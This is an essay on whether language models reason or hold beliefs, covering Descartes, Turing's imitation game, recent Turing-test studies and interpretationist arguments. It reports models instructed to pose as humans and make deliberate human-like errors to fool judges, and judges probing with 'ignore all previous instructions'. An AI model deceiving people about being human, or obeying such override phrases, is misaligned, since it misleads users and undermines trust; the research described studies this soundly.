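# Whether language models that talk rationally are rational, and why being indistinguishable from a person does not settle it

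## What language models are and what is being asked about them

In 1637 the French philosopher René Descartes claimed in *Discourse on the method* that no machine could ever hold a conversation. He could imagine a machine that pronounces words, and even one that cries out that it is hurt when touched in a particular place, but not one that arranges words in new ways to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it, as even the dullest person can. Language models, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do this. They answer questions on almost any subject, give reasons for their answers and take back mistakes. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a system that talks like this understands and reasons, or only produces the words that a speaker who understands and reasons would produce.

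Descartes argued that no machine could cope with all the occasions of life as reason does. He called reason a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action. Because life presents more occasions than any machine could have arrangements for, he thought it "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes, for a machine to cope with them all. He added that parrots have the organs for speech and pronounce words but do not speak so as to show that they understand, while people born deaf and unable to speak invent signs to make their thoughts known. Language models contradict his premise that a machine needs a separate arrangement for each action. A language model uses a single network to handle every remark, and the network acquired its settings by training, a possibility Descartes did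 not consider. *Language and Thought* (2025) calls language models the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning across domains, meaning that they regularly make reasonably good inferences over a wide range of subjects.

So Descartes was wrong about machines, but he may still have been right that apt speech of unlimited range is a sure sign of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that someone who keeps this belief and then meets a machine that talks this way has evidence that machines can think. One could equally conclude that apt speech was never a sure sign of thought, and merely had no counterexamples while only humans could talk. The choice between these conclusions depends partly on how the machines come to talk.

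### How a chatbot is made

A language model is an artificial neural network, which is a large mathematical function built from many simple connected units. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common program splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each of these into a vector, a list of numbers that one can think of as encoding the token's possible meanings, and then revises the vector using the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, but the animal features may disappear if "baseball" came earlier.

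In pretraining, engineers run the network over a vast body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and computer code. At each point the network computes a probability for every token that might come next, given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenₙ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenₙ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a good network gives "be" a high probability. During training, an algorithm compares the network's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. To write text, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the base model, which this training produces, as good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions or conversing.

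Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. Engineers first train it on example requests with suitable responses. People then rate its outputs, and further training makes the kinds of response they prefer more probable. Raters can reward helpfulness, brevity or truthfulness, and truthfulness matters for the question of belief. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, training can reward correct answers directly. Many recent models also learn to write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Each new token goes back into the input, so the network can build on its intermediate results and solve multi-step problems that it could not solve in a single pass.

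Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer that a language model cannot reason because it only predicts the next token. They find two mistakes in this inference. It ignores post-training, which optimises the network for things other than prediction, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection shaped humans for reproduction, but humans also do many other things. Rejecting the inference does not show that language models can reason.

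### A train, a meeting and three questions

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her train leaves at 9:40, the journey takes 2 hours 50 minutes and she has a meeting at 12:15. The model answers that she will arrive at 12:30, 15 minutes late. When she writes back that the meeting has moved to 12:45, the model withdraws its conclusion and answers that she will be on time, because she still arrives at 12:30, 15 minutes before the meeting. A sensible person would also have withdrawn the claim that she will be late, because it depended on the time of the meeting, and kept the arrival time, which did not.

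People who ask whether the model "really thinks" here often combine three questions. Does it understand words like "train" and "meeting", or does it only put them where a competent speaker would? Does it believe anything, such as that the meeting is at 12:45? Is it rational, meaning that it mostly responds well to reasons? These questions are separate even for people, who can understand a sentence without believing it and can believe many things for bad reasons.

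The details of training start to matter when we ask whether language models have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system can contain information without believing it. People learn things from a dictionary or from animal tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. The paper therefore finds it too quick to argue that language models have beliefs because they know that Paris is the capital of France and whoever knows something believes it. Even an inner state that represents the world may not be a belief, according to the paper, because a belief is defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is making a mistake, but someone who merely imagines it is not.

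They argue on this basis that a base model's inner states are not beliefs, because pretraining holds those states to the standard of helping to predict text, not to the standard of truth. The network may well build an internal model of the world to predict text, but an inaccurate model would serve that purpose better if it improved the predictions. Post-training can make truth part of the states' function, because when raters reward truthful answers, training selects inner states for their contribution to truthfulness.

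That argument works only if the standard for an inner state comes from what training selected it for, and philosophers who tie belief to present behaviour will not accept that. It also works only if raters reward true answers, but raters can only reward answers that seem true to them. Automatic checks narrow the gap between seeming true and being true in arithmetic, but they help much less in subjects like history.

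The three questions are separate, but an answer to one may settle another. In *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, Ludwig describes as the majority view that beliefs occur only in largely rational patterns. We would not say that a person believes there is a gun in the desk drawer unless she also believed that guns fire bullets and that drawers open and have space in them. Similarly, if a traveller accepted that she arrives by train at 12:30 and that her meeting starts at 12:45, but had no inclination to conclude that she would be there in time, we would doubt that she had understood either fact. If the majority view is right, a system that is not largely rational has no beliefs. Some philosophers go further. Davidson, as Ludwig reports him, holds that thought also requires language, so that a creature has thought, language and rationality together or has none of them.

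### Rational, irrational and arational

"Rational" has two opposites, "arational" and "irrational", which Hofweber and colleagues illustrate with a toaster and a person who holds contradictory beliefs. The toaster is arational because it is not the kind of thing that responds to reasons, and so no standard of reasoning applies to it. The person is irrational because the standards apply to her and she fails to meet them. Davidson (2004), in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, called irrationality "a failure within the house of reason".

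"Rational" also has a thin sense, in which any system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do. Nobody disputes that a timetable program that never gives a wrong connection is rational in this sense. The dispute is about what Hofweber and colleagues call representational rationality, which requires behaviour to arise in the proper way from inner states that represent the world, as a person's plans arise from her beliefs and desires.

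At least one published argument depends on the difference between the irrational and the arational. The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued in 2024 that language models do not think, because if they did, they would be both rational and not rational. They said models would not be rational because their premises could only concern statistical patterns among words, and such premises do not support conclusions about the world. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager reply in *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) that an irrational system would still think, because being irrational means making incorrect inferences, and making any inference, even an incorrect one, is thinking.

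This is surely right about single mistakes. But Stoljar and Zhang had in mind a supposed thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence, and they can reply that such a creature makes no inferences at all, good or bad. Ludwig gives a reason to agree with them. If we imagine a creature's attitudes becoming more incoherent, it becomes less clear that the creature has attitudes. We can recognise errors only against a background of things done sensibly. Judging by what they write, language models are nowhere near such total failure. But Stoljar and Zhang's objection concerns what the inner states would be about, and the number of correct answers doesn't settle that. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves suspect that language models, if they think, are arational thinkers whose thoughts follow one another by association alone. Whether this is possible depends on what an inference is.

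Having the capacity to reason also differs from reasoning well on a given occasion. Cognitive scientists call the capacity "competence" and how someone actually reasons "performance". Ludwig's example is a puzzle with four cards that show E, C, 5 and 4. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to check that every vowel has an odd number on its back by turning over as few cards as possible. The right choice is E and 4, because a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Many college students turn over E and 5. They see the mistake when somebody explains it, which is a good reason to think they had the capacity but failed to use it.

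One answer does not show whether a language model can add times. If the model had put the arrival at 12:20, it might still be able to add times, and its right answer might have come from a near copy of the problem in its training text or from a superficial cue. Millière and Buckner therefore recommend testing models on new problems under controlled conditions and studying the mechanisms inside the network. We should also specify what is supposed to have the capacity. Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from its many running instances. A capacity belongs most naturally to the model, because all its conversations use the same weights, while withdrawing a conclusion is an event in one conversation.

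### What the behaviour is and what it is a sign of

Suppose a model passes every such check and talks sensibly about whatever comes up. Two questions remain about how this behaviour relates to rationality. The constitutive question is whether rationality consists in behaving this way, so that any system that does so is thereby rational. The evidential question is whether the behaviour is a good sign of rationality, whatever rationality turns out to be, just as spots are a good sign of measles but are not the disease itself.

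Descartes used his test to detect thought, which he placed in a soul. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), he took apt speech to be the only reliable external indication of thought. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, also separates the nature of intelligence from the means of detecting it, but he argues that its nature matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent. He finds the same attitude in Alan Turing, the mathematician who proposed a test by conversation in 1950. Rapaport's argument may be good advice about the social effects of chatbots, but it doesn't answer either question about rationality.

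The distinction explains why many people feel pulled in two directions here. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2008) observes that philosophers generally deny that passing a conversation test is sufficient for intelligence, since intelligence may logically require something beyond behaviour. Yet he writes that if a machine did pass a full test, it would seem mere orneriness to deny that it was intelligent. These attitudes are compatible if the philosophers' denial is about the constitutive question and the reluctance to deny the machine's intelligence is about the evidential one.

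The strength of the evidence depends on a comparison. Let R stand for the system's being rational and B for its behaviour. By Bayes's rule, the observation of B multiplies the odds in favour of R by

P(B | R) / P(B | not R)

If a creature from another planet began to converse sensibly, this ratio would be enormous, because it is hard to see how the creature could do so without being rational. A system trained on trillions of words, most of them written by rational people, is a harder case, because its training gives it another way to produce sensible talk and so may raise the probability of B without R. People disagree about how much, but the increase is presumably larger for a stock phrase than for the solution to a problem that nobody has posed before.

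In the train conversation, the model withdrew its conclusion and cited the new time of the meeting. What would have to be true for it to have withdrawn the conclusion *for that reason*? The new time is a good reason, but people can have a good reason and cite it while acting for a different one. For example, an employee who gives in whenever the boss corrects them may give a good justification each time. Similarly, a model that had learned from its raters to give way whenever a user objects could have written the same reply.

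Other messages would show the difference. If the user had written that the meeting had moved to 12:20, a model that followed the reason would still have said she would be late, but would have changed the figure from 15 minutes to 10. If she had written that the meeting had moved to another room on the same corridor, the model would have kept both the claim and the figure. Some philosophers would say that getting all such cases right is what responding to the reason consists in. Others would first want to know whether something inside the network represented the time of the meeting and caused the change, or how the network's words came to be about trains and meetings at all.

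## What it means for a machine to be indistinguishable from a person

The usual test of whether a machine can talk like a person comes from a guessing game. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) imagined an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, he gave the woman's part to a man. Most people now describe the game as one in which a machine and a person both try to convince a judge that they are human.

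Turing offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?". He wrote that trying to answer the old question by looking at how people normally use the words "machine" and "think" would lead to settling it by opinion poll, which he called absurd. The game is more definite, and typing hides the players' looks and voices from the interrogator, who can ask about almost anything. Turing's examples include a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The imagined player takes about 30 seconds over the sum and answers 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't mention the error, but he writes later that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

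Turing accepted that losing the imitation game proves little about whether a machine thinks. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do. People would do badly if they had to pretend to be computers, because their slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give them away.

Turing gave more attention to an objection from Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon. Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and not "by the chance fall of symbols". Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the same is true of another person. He observed that people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing about this continually.

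He then imagined an oral examination of a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep this up as "an easy contrivance".

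This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof from the inside, but it is weaker against someone who has grounds besides talk for extending the convention to people. Other people have brains like ours and learned to talk much as we did, and neither is true of a language model. To extend the convention to machines, we would need an argument that talk is enough without these similarities.

### What Turing thought a win would show

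Turing's readers disagree about whether he thought winning the imitation game was sufficient for thought. In some passages he seems to say so. He writes, for instance, that if a machine can play the game well, we need not be troubled by the possibility of machines that think quite differently from people. If that was his view, a single machine that won without thinking would refute him. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* denies that he made indistinguishability logically sufficient for thought, and treats the game as a way of comparing human and machine performance by experiment. The oral examination fits this reading, because examiners treat good answers as evidence that a student understands but know that a well-coached student can sometimes fool them.

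Rapaport argues that Turing was describing how people come to judge that something is intelligent. He relies on Turing's prediction that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction. A recollection by Turing's friend, the logician Robin Gandy, quoted in Copeland's *The Essential Turing* (2004), offers some support for this reading. Gandy remembered Turing's paper as propaganda more than a contribution to philosophy, and recalled Turing reading parts of it aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

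Sufficiency seems the least likely of these readings. Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and it would be odd for him to offer a sufficient condition for something he considered meaningless. He may well have meant the game both as a source of evidence and as a forecast of how people would talk.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast is separate from his criterion. He was guessing how well machines would play by then, and he did not say that a machine that reached this level would be thinking.

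### Indistinguishable to whom?

Two systems are indistinguishable only to a particular judge, in a given time, through a given channel, and while the systems follow given instructions. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, borrow a definition from cryptography that makes the judge explicit. A judge D talks either to B or to a system A that has instructions to imitate B, each with probability 1/2, and then guesses which it was. For that judge, A passes as B if

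P(D guesses correctly) ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small allowed margin above chance. The definition also shows why failing proves little. Suppose B asks everyone it talks to for a password that only copies of B possess. A system with all of B's abilities would fail at once if it had never met B.

Whether people can tell a machine from a person also depends on the medium and length of the conversation. *Who are you?* describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute typed chats and recognized bots in only 60% of their games against them. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges of spoken dialogues were right nearly three quarters of the time. These tests differ in other ways, but voices probably give a judge more evidence.

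Claims that a machine is indistinguishable from a person vary greatly in strength. A machine can easily deceive one judge once. It is harder to keep ordinary judges from doing better than chance in a short chat, and much harder to do the same with any expert who has unlimited time and may ask anything. Full behavioural equivalence is stronger still, because it requires the machine to respond as a person would to every possible input, including those no expert would think of trying. No two people are behaviourally equivalent, so the machine would have to match some particular person, real or possible.

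No finite test can establish behavioural equivalence. If a machine matches a person on any list of questions, a second machine could give the same answers to those questions and print nonsense in reply to everything else. The test results would fit both machines. Turing gave a practical example while making a different point. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would reply to untried numbers. Trying them all at two seconds each would take more than 500 million years.

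Nobody has tested a machine or a person on every possible input. We expect people to keep talking sensibly because we know roughly what kind of thing they are, and we could extrapolate from a machine's answers in the same way if we knew enough about how it produces them. The difference between passing tests and being equivalent to a person matters because many of the philosophical arguments concern a machine that is assumed to behave perfectly, such as Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a table. No experiment has shown that a language model meets that assumption.

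### Five minutes, then fifteen

The best evidence about ordinary judges comes from the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released their first results in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge chatted with a person in one window and an AI system in another, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. The 1,023 games in the analysis had a median of eight messages.

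The AI systems were three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that uses simple rules to build replies from keywords in a remark. All the language models received a minimal instruction to convince the judge that they were human, with some background about the game. In other games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human.

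| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Turing's forecast came true about a quarter of a century late. GPT-4.5 fulfilled it even without the persona, since judges then picked out the real person in only 64% of games.

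Jones and Bergen repeated the five-minute experiment with 205 new Prolific participants, who had to talk for a full fifteen minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The LLaMa and ELIZA figures are each about ten points lower than in the five-minute Prolific games. The extra time may have helped the judges a little, but differences of this size could also be due to chance.

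Of the five-minute games, 61% included small talk on topics such as the witness's day or job, and half included questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so most did not use the time as Turing had imagined. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style, such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation. Some cited only a feeling. Judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this.

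### A judge who is reliably wrong

Jones and Bergen conclude that GPT-4.5 passed. In one sense it did better than pass, since judges picked it as the person 73% of the time. But judges who do this are still telling the two apart, because they respond to some difference in the conversations and attach the wrong labels. Reversing their verdicts would identify the real person in 73% of games. If indistinguishable means that the verdicts carry no information about who is who, we should measure how far the rate is from 50% in either direction. GPT-4.5 with the persona is then 23 points away and ELIZA is 27 points away, so these judges separated GPT-4.5 from people nearly as well as they separated ELIZA from people.

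The definition that Mitropolsky and colleagues use does not register this, because it only limits how often the judge is right. A judge who is always wrong satisfies it perfectly. To rule out such cases we would need

|P(D guesses correctly) − 1/2| ≤ ε

By this standard, LLaMa's 56% is much closer to indistinguishability than GPT-4.5's 73%. But the 56% is an average of 45% among undergraduates and 65% among Prolific participants, and 65% is clearly above chance. Even an average of exactly 50% could result from half the judges always being right and the other half always being wrong, in which case every judge could separate the machine from the person. The best evidence that LLaMa is indistinguishable from a person in five minutes comes from the undergraduates, but they played only 108 games against it with the persona, so the true rate for them could plausibly lie anywhere from about 36%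 to 55%.

Jones and Bergen anticipate the objection. They say that if two real people competed, one of them might also win most of the time because of personality or manner, so a machine need only seem more human than most people do. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. This fairly defends the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass for a person. It also fits Turing's wording, since he asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with a machine as with a man and a woman, and being wrong more often would presumably count as success. But a machine can pass for a person without being indistinguishable from one.

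AI systems can often find differences that people miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) took 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games and asked AI systems which conversation in each pair was between two humans. The original human judges had been right in 55% of these games. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI writing from its statistical patterns, was right in 89%. When the witness had a persona, the human judges fell to 40% and Claude to 59%, but GPTZero did as well as before. GPTZero did badly only against ELIZA, scoring 59% where Claude scored 100%, presumably because ELIZA's canned sentences lack the statistical patterns of a language model's text.

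These judges had some advantages, since they are newer than the models they judged and may have seen those models' writing in training. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tested more directly whether the difference is absent from the text or the judge overlooks it. They took written answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, and kept only the correct ones. Each of 3,824 people then saw one human and one AI answer to the same question. Participants had to pick out the human answer in half the trials and the AI answer in the other half.

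Judges' success was measured by d′, which is 0 for guessing and negative for a judge who tends to be wrong. When people had to pick the human answer, they scored 1.10 against GPT-4's writing but only 0.27 against GPT-5's. GPT-5 scored 2.01 when judging its own model's writing. So GPT-5's answers still differed detectably from human ones, and a simple statistical classifier that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors identified them with 92.5% accuracy. GPT-4 scored −1.11 when asked for the human answer because it distinguished the answers by length but wrongly labelled the longer ones as human.

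GPT-5 had no instructions to imitate people in this study, and single answers are easier to analyse than live conversations. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports a messier setting, in which 17 people and 19 language models held group discussions and each acted as both judge and witness. The participants still sometimes took models for humans.

### What passing measures

All the answers that Zhao and colleagues used were correct, so the typing errors and punctuation that separated people from GPT-5 had nothing to do with who had understood the stories. A machine can be recognised, or escape recognition, for reasons unrelated to understanding. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen likewise explained that the models in his own experiment won by making mistakes as a human would, not by showing how much they knew. Judges who chose a witness because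 it lacked some knowledge were among the most accurate, so to win their votes a model had to seem ignorant of things most people don't know.

Imitating human mistakes might take considerable intelligence. A machine that works out a sum, considers how people usually go wrong and then gives a believable wrong answer has done more than a machine that only adds. But a machine that cannot add could give the same wrong answer, and the judge sees only the answer. A persona can also reduce the evidence the judge has, since a machine posing as an introverted young person may plausibly say very little.

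GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with its persona and 36% without it, though both versions have the same weights and so presumably the same capacity to reason. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can solve problems that ELIZA's rules can't handle. The win rate therefore doesn't measure how well a system reasons. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a witness fits the judge's expectations of people and defies the judge's expectations of AI. They deny that a model could win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person in the other window. That seems too strong, because a machine can win on style whenever the judge decides that way, and in 88% of the five-minute games nobody tested knowledge or reasoning.

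ELIZA's wins illustrate how much depends on judges' expectations. Many of the judges who chose ELIZA as the human said they found it sarcastic or rude and did not think an AI would behave like that. This differs from the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to read more understanding into ELIZA than its rules justify. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports the view of the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but survives with language models. The fifteen-minute games fit this observation. The impression could still be wrong, because a more capable system might simply produce a stronger ELIZA effect.

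Conversation can still be evidence of understanding, depending on what the judge is trying to find out. Rapaport takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett a contrast between friendly conversation, in which an ordinary person has no particular reason for suspicion, and aggressive probing by an expert. Turing's oral examination is a kind of probing. He described it as the imitation game without the human competitor, and as a way to discover whether someone really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". The examiner doesn't need to work out whether the candidate is human. A chatbot that admits to being a machine therefore loses the imitation game immediately, but it can still answer an examiner's questions, such as why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

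## The case that the right conduct in conversation is enough

Suppose a chatbot did well in an oral examination like Turing's, however long it lasted and whatever the examiner asked. Some philosophers think nothing important would then remain to be found out. Their most direct argument answers the constitutive question with interpretationism, the view that having beliefs just is behaving in ways that make sense as a believer's behaviour.

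### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, began with three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we predict what an alarm clock will do from its materials and the laws of physics. It is easier to take the design stance and assume that the clock will work as designed, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Neither method is practical against a chess computer, so a human opponent takes the intentional stance and asks what the computer knows about the board and what it wants to capture. In taking this stance, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act reasonably given those beliefs and wants.

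He had introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and he now used it to define a believer as any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way.

The train conversation fits the definition well. When the user writes that her meeting has moved to 12:45, we can predict what the model will reply, though not its exact words, just as we could with a friend. The model has the new time, has already worked out that the train arrives at 12:30, and is trying to answer her question, so it will tell her that she will be on time.

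Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, tried something similar with ChatGPT 3.5. He asked where the novelist Honoré de Balzac married, and the model answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then denied that Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day and said the bride was in Berdychiv too. Frankish also described a woman called Sally, who wanted to visit the town where her favourite author, Balzac, had married. The model gave Berdychiv as her destination. Frankish argues that we could have predicted these replies only by ascribing to the model the belief that Balzac married there. From the design stance, we could have predicted only that it would give some suitable reply.

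An obvious objection is that the definition applies to everything, even a lectern, which behaves exactly as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replied that describing the lectern this way does not help us predict its behaviour, because we already knew it would stay put.

Another objection is that this view makes belief depend on the predictor's abilities. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would not need the intentional stance to predict us, but we would still have beliefs. Dennett answered that such Martians would miss something real. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares, but they might not see that countless other movements, by him or someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional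 stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

Dennett's criterion works less well for language models than Frankish's conversation suggests. In another trial, ChatGPT told Frankish that Balzac married in Paris. Dennett thought that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, and he could say the same of ChatGPT. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts his criterion and finds it harder to apply to language models than to people or animals, because a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context and models readily respond to a description of a situation by playing a part. We can tell that an actor who shouts "Fire!" on stage doesn't believe it because he stays where he is, but if a model produces only text, we can check its words only against more text.

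### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

Davidson reached a similar view by asking how we could understand a speaker whose language we did not know at all, a task he called radical interpretation. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts, and when, but does not know what the sentences mean or what the speaker believes. Knowing either would help the interpreter work out the other. If we knew that she believed it was raining, for example, we could guess what she meant by the sentence she uttered as she opened her umbrella. Since the interpreter begins with neither, he or she must start by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about her surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* lists these assumptions as two principles of charity, coherence and correspondence.

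The interpreter needs charity to work out what the model's words mean. Suppose the interpreter knows most of the English in the train conversation but not whether "late" means late or early. If it means early, the model's first reply is that someone arriving at 12:30 is early for a 12:15 meeting, and its next reply withdraws this when the meeting moves to 12:45. If it means late, both replies make sense. The interpreter chooses "late" because that reading makes the model rational. If no reading made the model largely rational, the interpreter would have no grounds for treating its output as speech.

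Someone who thinks beliefs are states inside the head could accept this point about method. Davidson needed the stronger premise that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything about what a speaker means and believes. Without that premise, charity might be our best method and still lead us to ascribe beliefs to something that has none. Frankish calls theories that require particular inner states "deep" and those of Dennett and Davidson "shallow". He prefers a shallow theory partly because we ascribe beliefs to one another every day without assuming anything about how brains are organised. That is a good reason to think our ordinary concept of belief doesn't include a theory of the brain, but the concept might still apply only to things with some suitable inner state, whatever that turns out to be.

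A transcript also gives an interpreter only part of what Davidson thought interpretation requires. We can check a transcript for coherence, but we can apply the principle of correspondence only if we see the speaker react to things we can see too, such as a train pulling in. The model reacted only to text. In a paper on Turing's test, Davidson denied that typed conversation alone could show that a machine meant anything by its words.

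### From answering a question to having a mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that we don't need a theory of belief to find out whether ChatGPT has beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) observes that most writers on the subject argue about one mental capacity or one class of mental states at a time. Cappelen and Dever argue for all of them together, from two premises.

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If we ask it for the capital of France, it tells us.
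2. These abilities bring others with them. Anything that reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and anything that knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, actions require intentions, and intentions require goals. Anything that can select answers to suit questions and actions to suit goals can reason.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT believes, wants, plans and reasons. Someone might accept their first premise, that ChatGPT understands and answers our questions, but reject the second and say that it knows nothing. Cappelen and Dever reply that we give students exams because correct answers show what they know, and that we would need a special reason to treat a chatbot's correct answers differently. Hofweber and colleagues offered such a reason: a dictionary contains information without knowing anything. But a dictionary doesn't understand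 our questions, and according to the first premise ChatGPT does. The argument therefore depends mostly on that premise.

Cappelen and Dever think we can simply observe that chatbots understand us. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we ask some Mandarin speakers to talk to her, and we don't need a theory of what a language is first. For readers who want an argument, they add that people are excellent at detecting minds, succeeding by their estimate well over 99% of the time, and that users overwhelmingly judge that chatbots understand them. They conclude that we should trust that judgment unless we have evidence against it.

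Cappelen and Dever's argument answers the evidential question. They deny that they are functionalists and accept that something without a mind could behave as we do. They compare this to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. He could be innocent, but that possibility alone gives us no reason to doubt his guilt. Learning that he was a surgeon who had rushed over to help would give us one. A sceptic about language models needs a similar discovery, and may cite the fact that the models learned to talk from human writing.

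The success rate is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes mostly from easy cases like people and refrigerators. Until recently, everything that could keep up a conversation was a person, so we may have been detecting people rather than minds. Cappelen and Dever reply that we readily ascribe thoughts to fictional creatures that look nothing like us. This shows that we would ascribe thoughts to a talking thing of any shape, but not that we would be right to, because in fiction the author decides who has a mind. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges sometimes mistook ELIZA for the person, which is evidence from a harder case, though some of these errors may have come from forcing the judges to choose between two witnesses.

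### Does "it answered me" mean what it says?

People also say that their refrigerator is angry with them, but nobody infers that it has emotions. If talk about chatbots is equally loose, it doesn't support the first premise. Cappelen and Dever point out that we withdraw the refrigerator remark as soon as someone asks whether refrigerators can really be angry. But someone who says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will insist, if challenged, that it did, and describe the directions. We can also say that Simon and ChatGPT both answered our question, which would be odd if "answered" were literal for Simon and loose for ChatGPT.

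These tests make it likely that people mean what they say, but they may mean something quite modest. A cash machine asks for a PIN. If somebody doubts that it really asks, we will say that of course it does, but we don't conclude that it wants to know the number. "Ask" therefore has an undemanding sense that is literally true of a machine without wants, and "answer" may have one too. If so, the first premise is obviously true in the undemanding sense, but the second premise needs the demanding one. Cappelen and Dever could fairly reply that a cash machine asks everyone the same thing, whereas a chatbot explains and corrects its answers and adapts them to the person. But that reply relies on the range of the chatbot's behaviour and no longer on how people describe it.

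The philosopher Fintan Mallory proposed in 2023 that users are playing a game of make-believe. Cappelen and Dever compare this to a children's tea party where leaves count as teacups. Likewise, when the words "Madrid is the capital of Spain" appear on the screen, it becomes true in the game that the chatbot has told us so. Cappelen and Dever object that players can stop a game or change its rules, but nobody decides to treat that sentence as a question about Hitchcock films. Users also deny that they are pretending. This seems to refute the claim that they are pretending. A fictionalist could still recommend that we treat such talk as make-believe from now on, but would first have to give a reason to think the talk is false.

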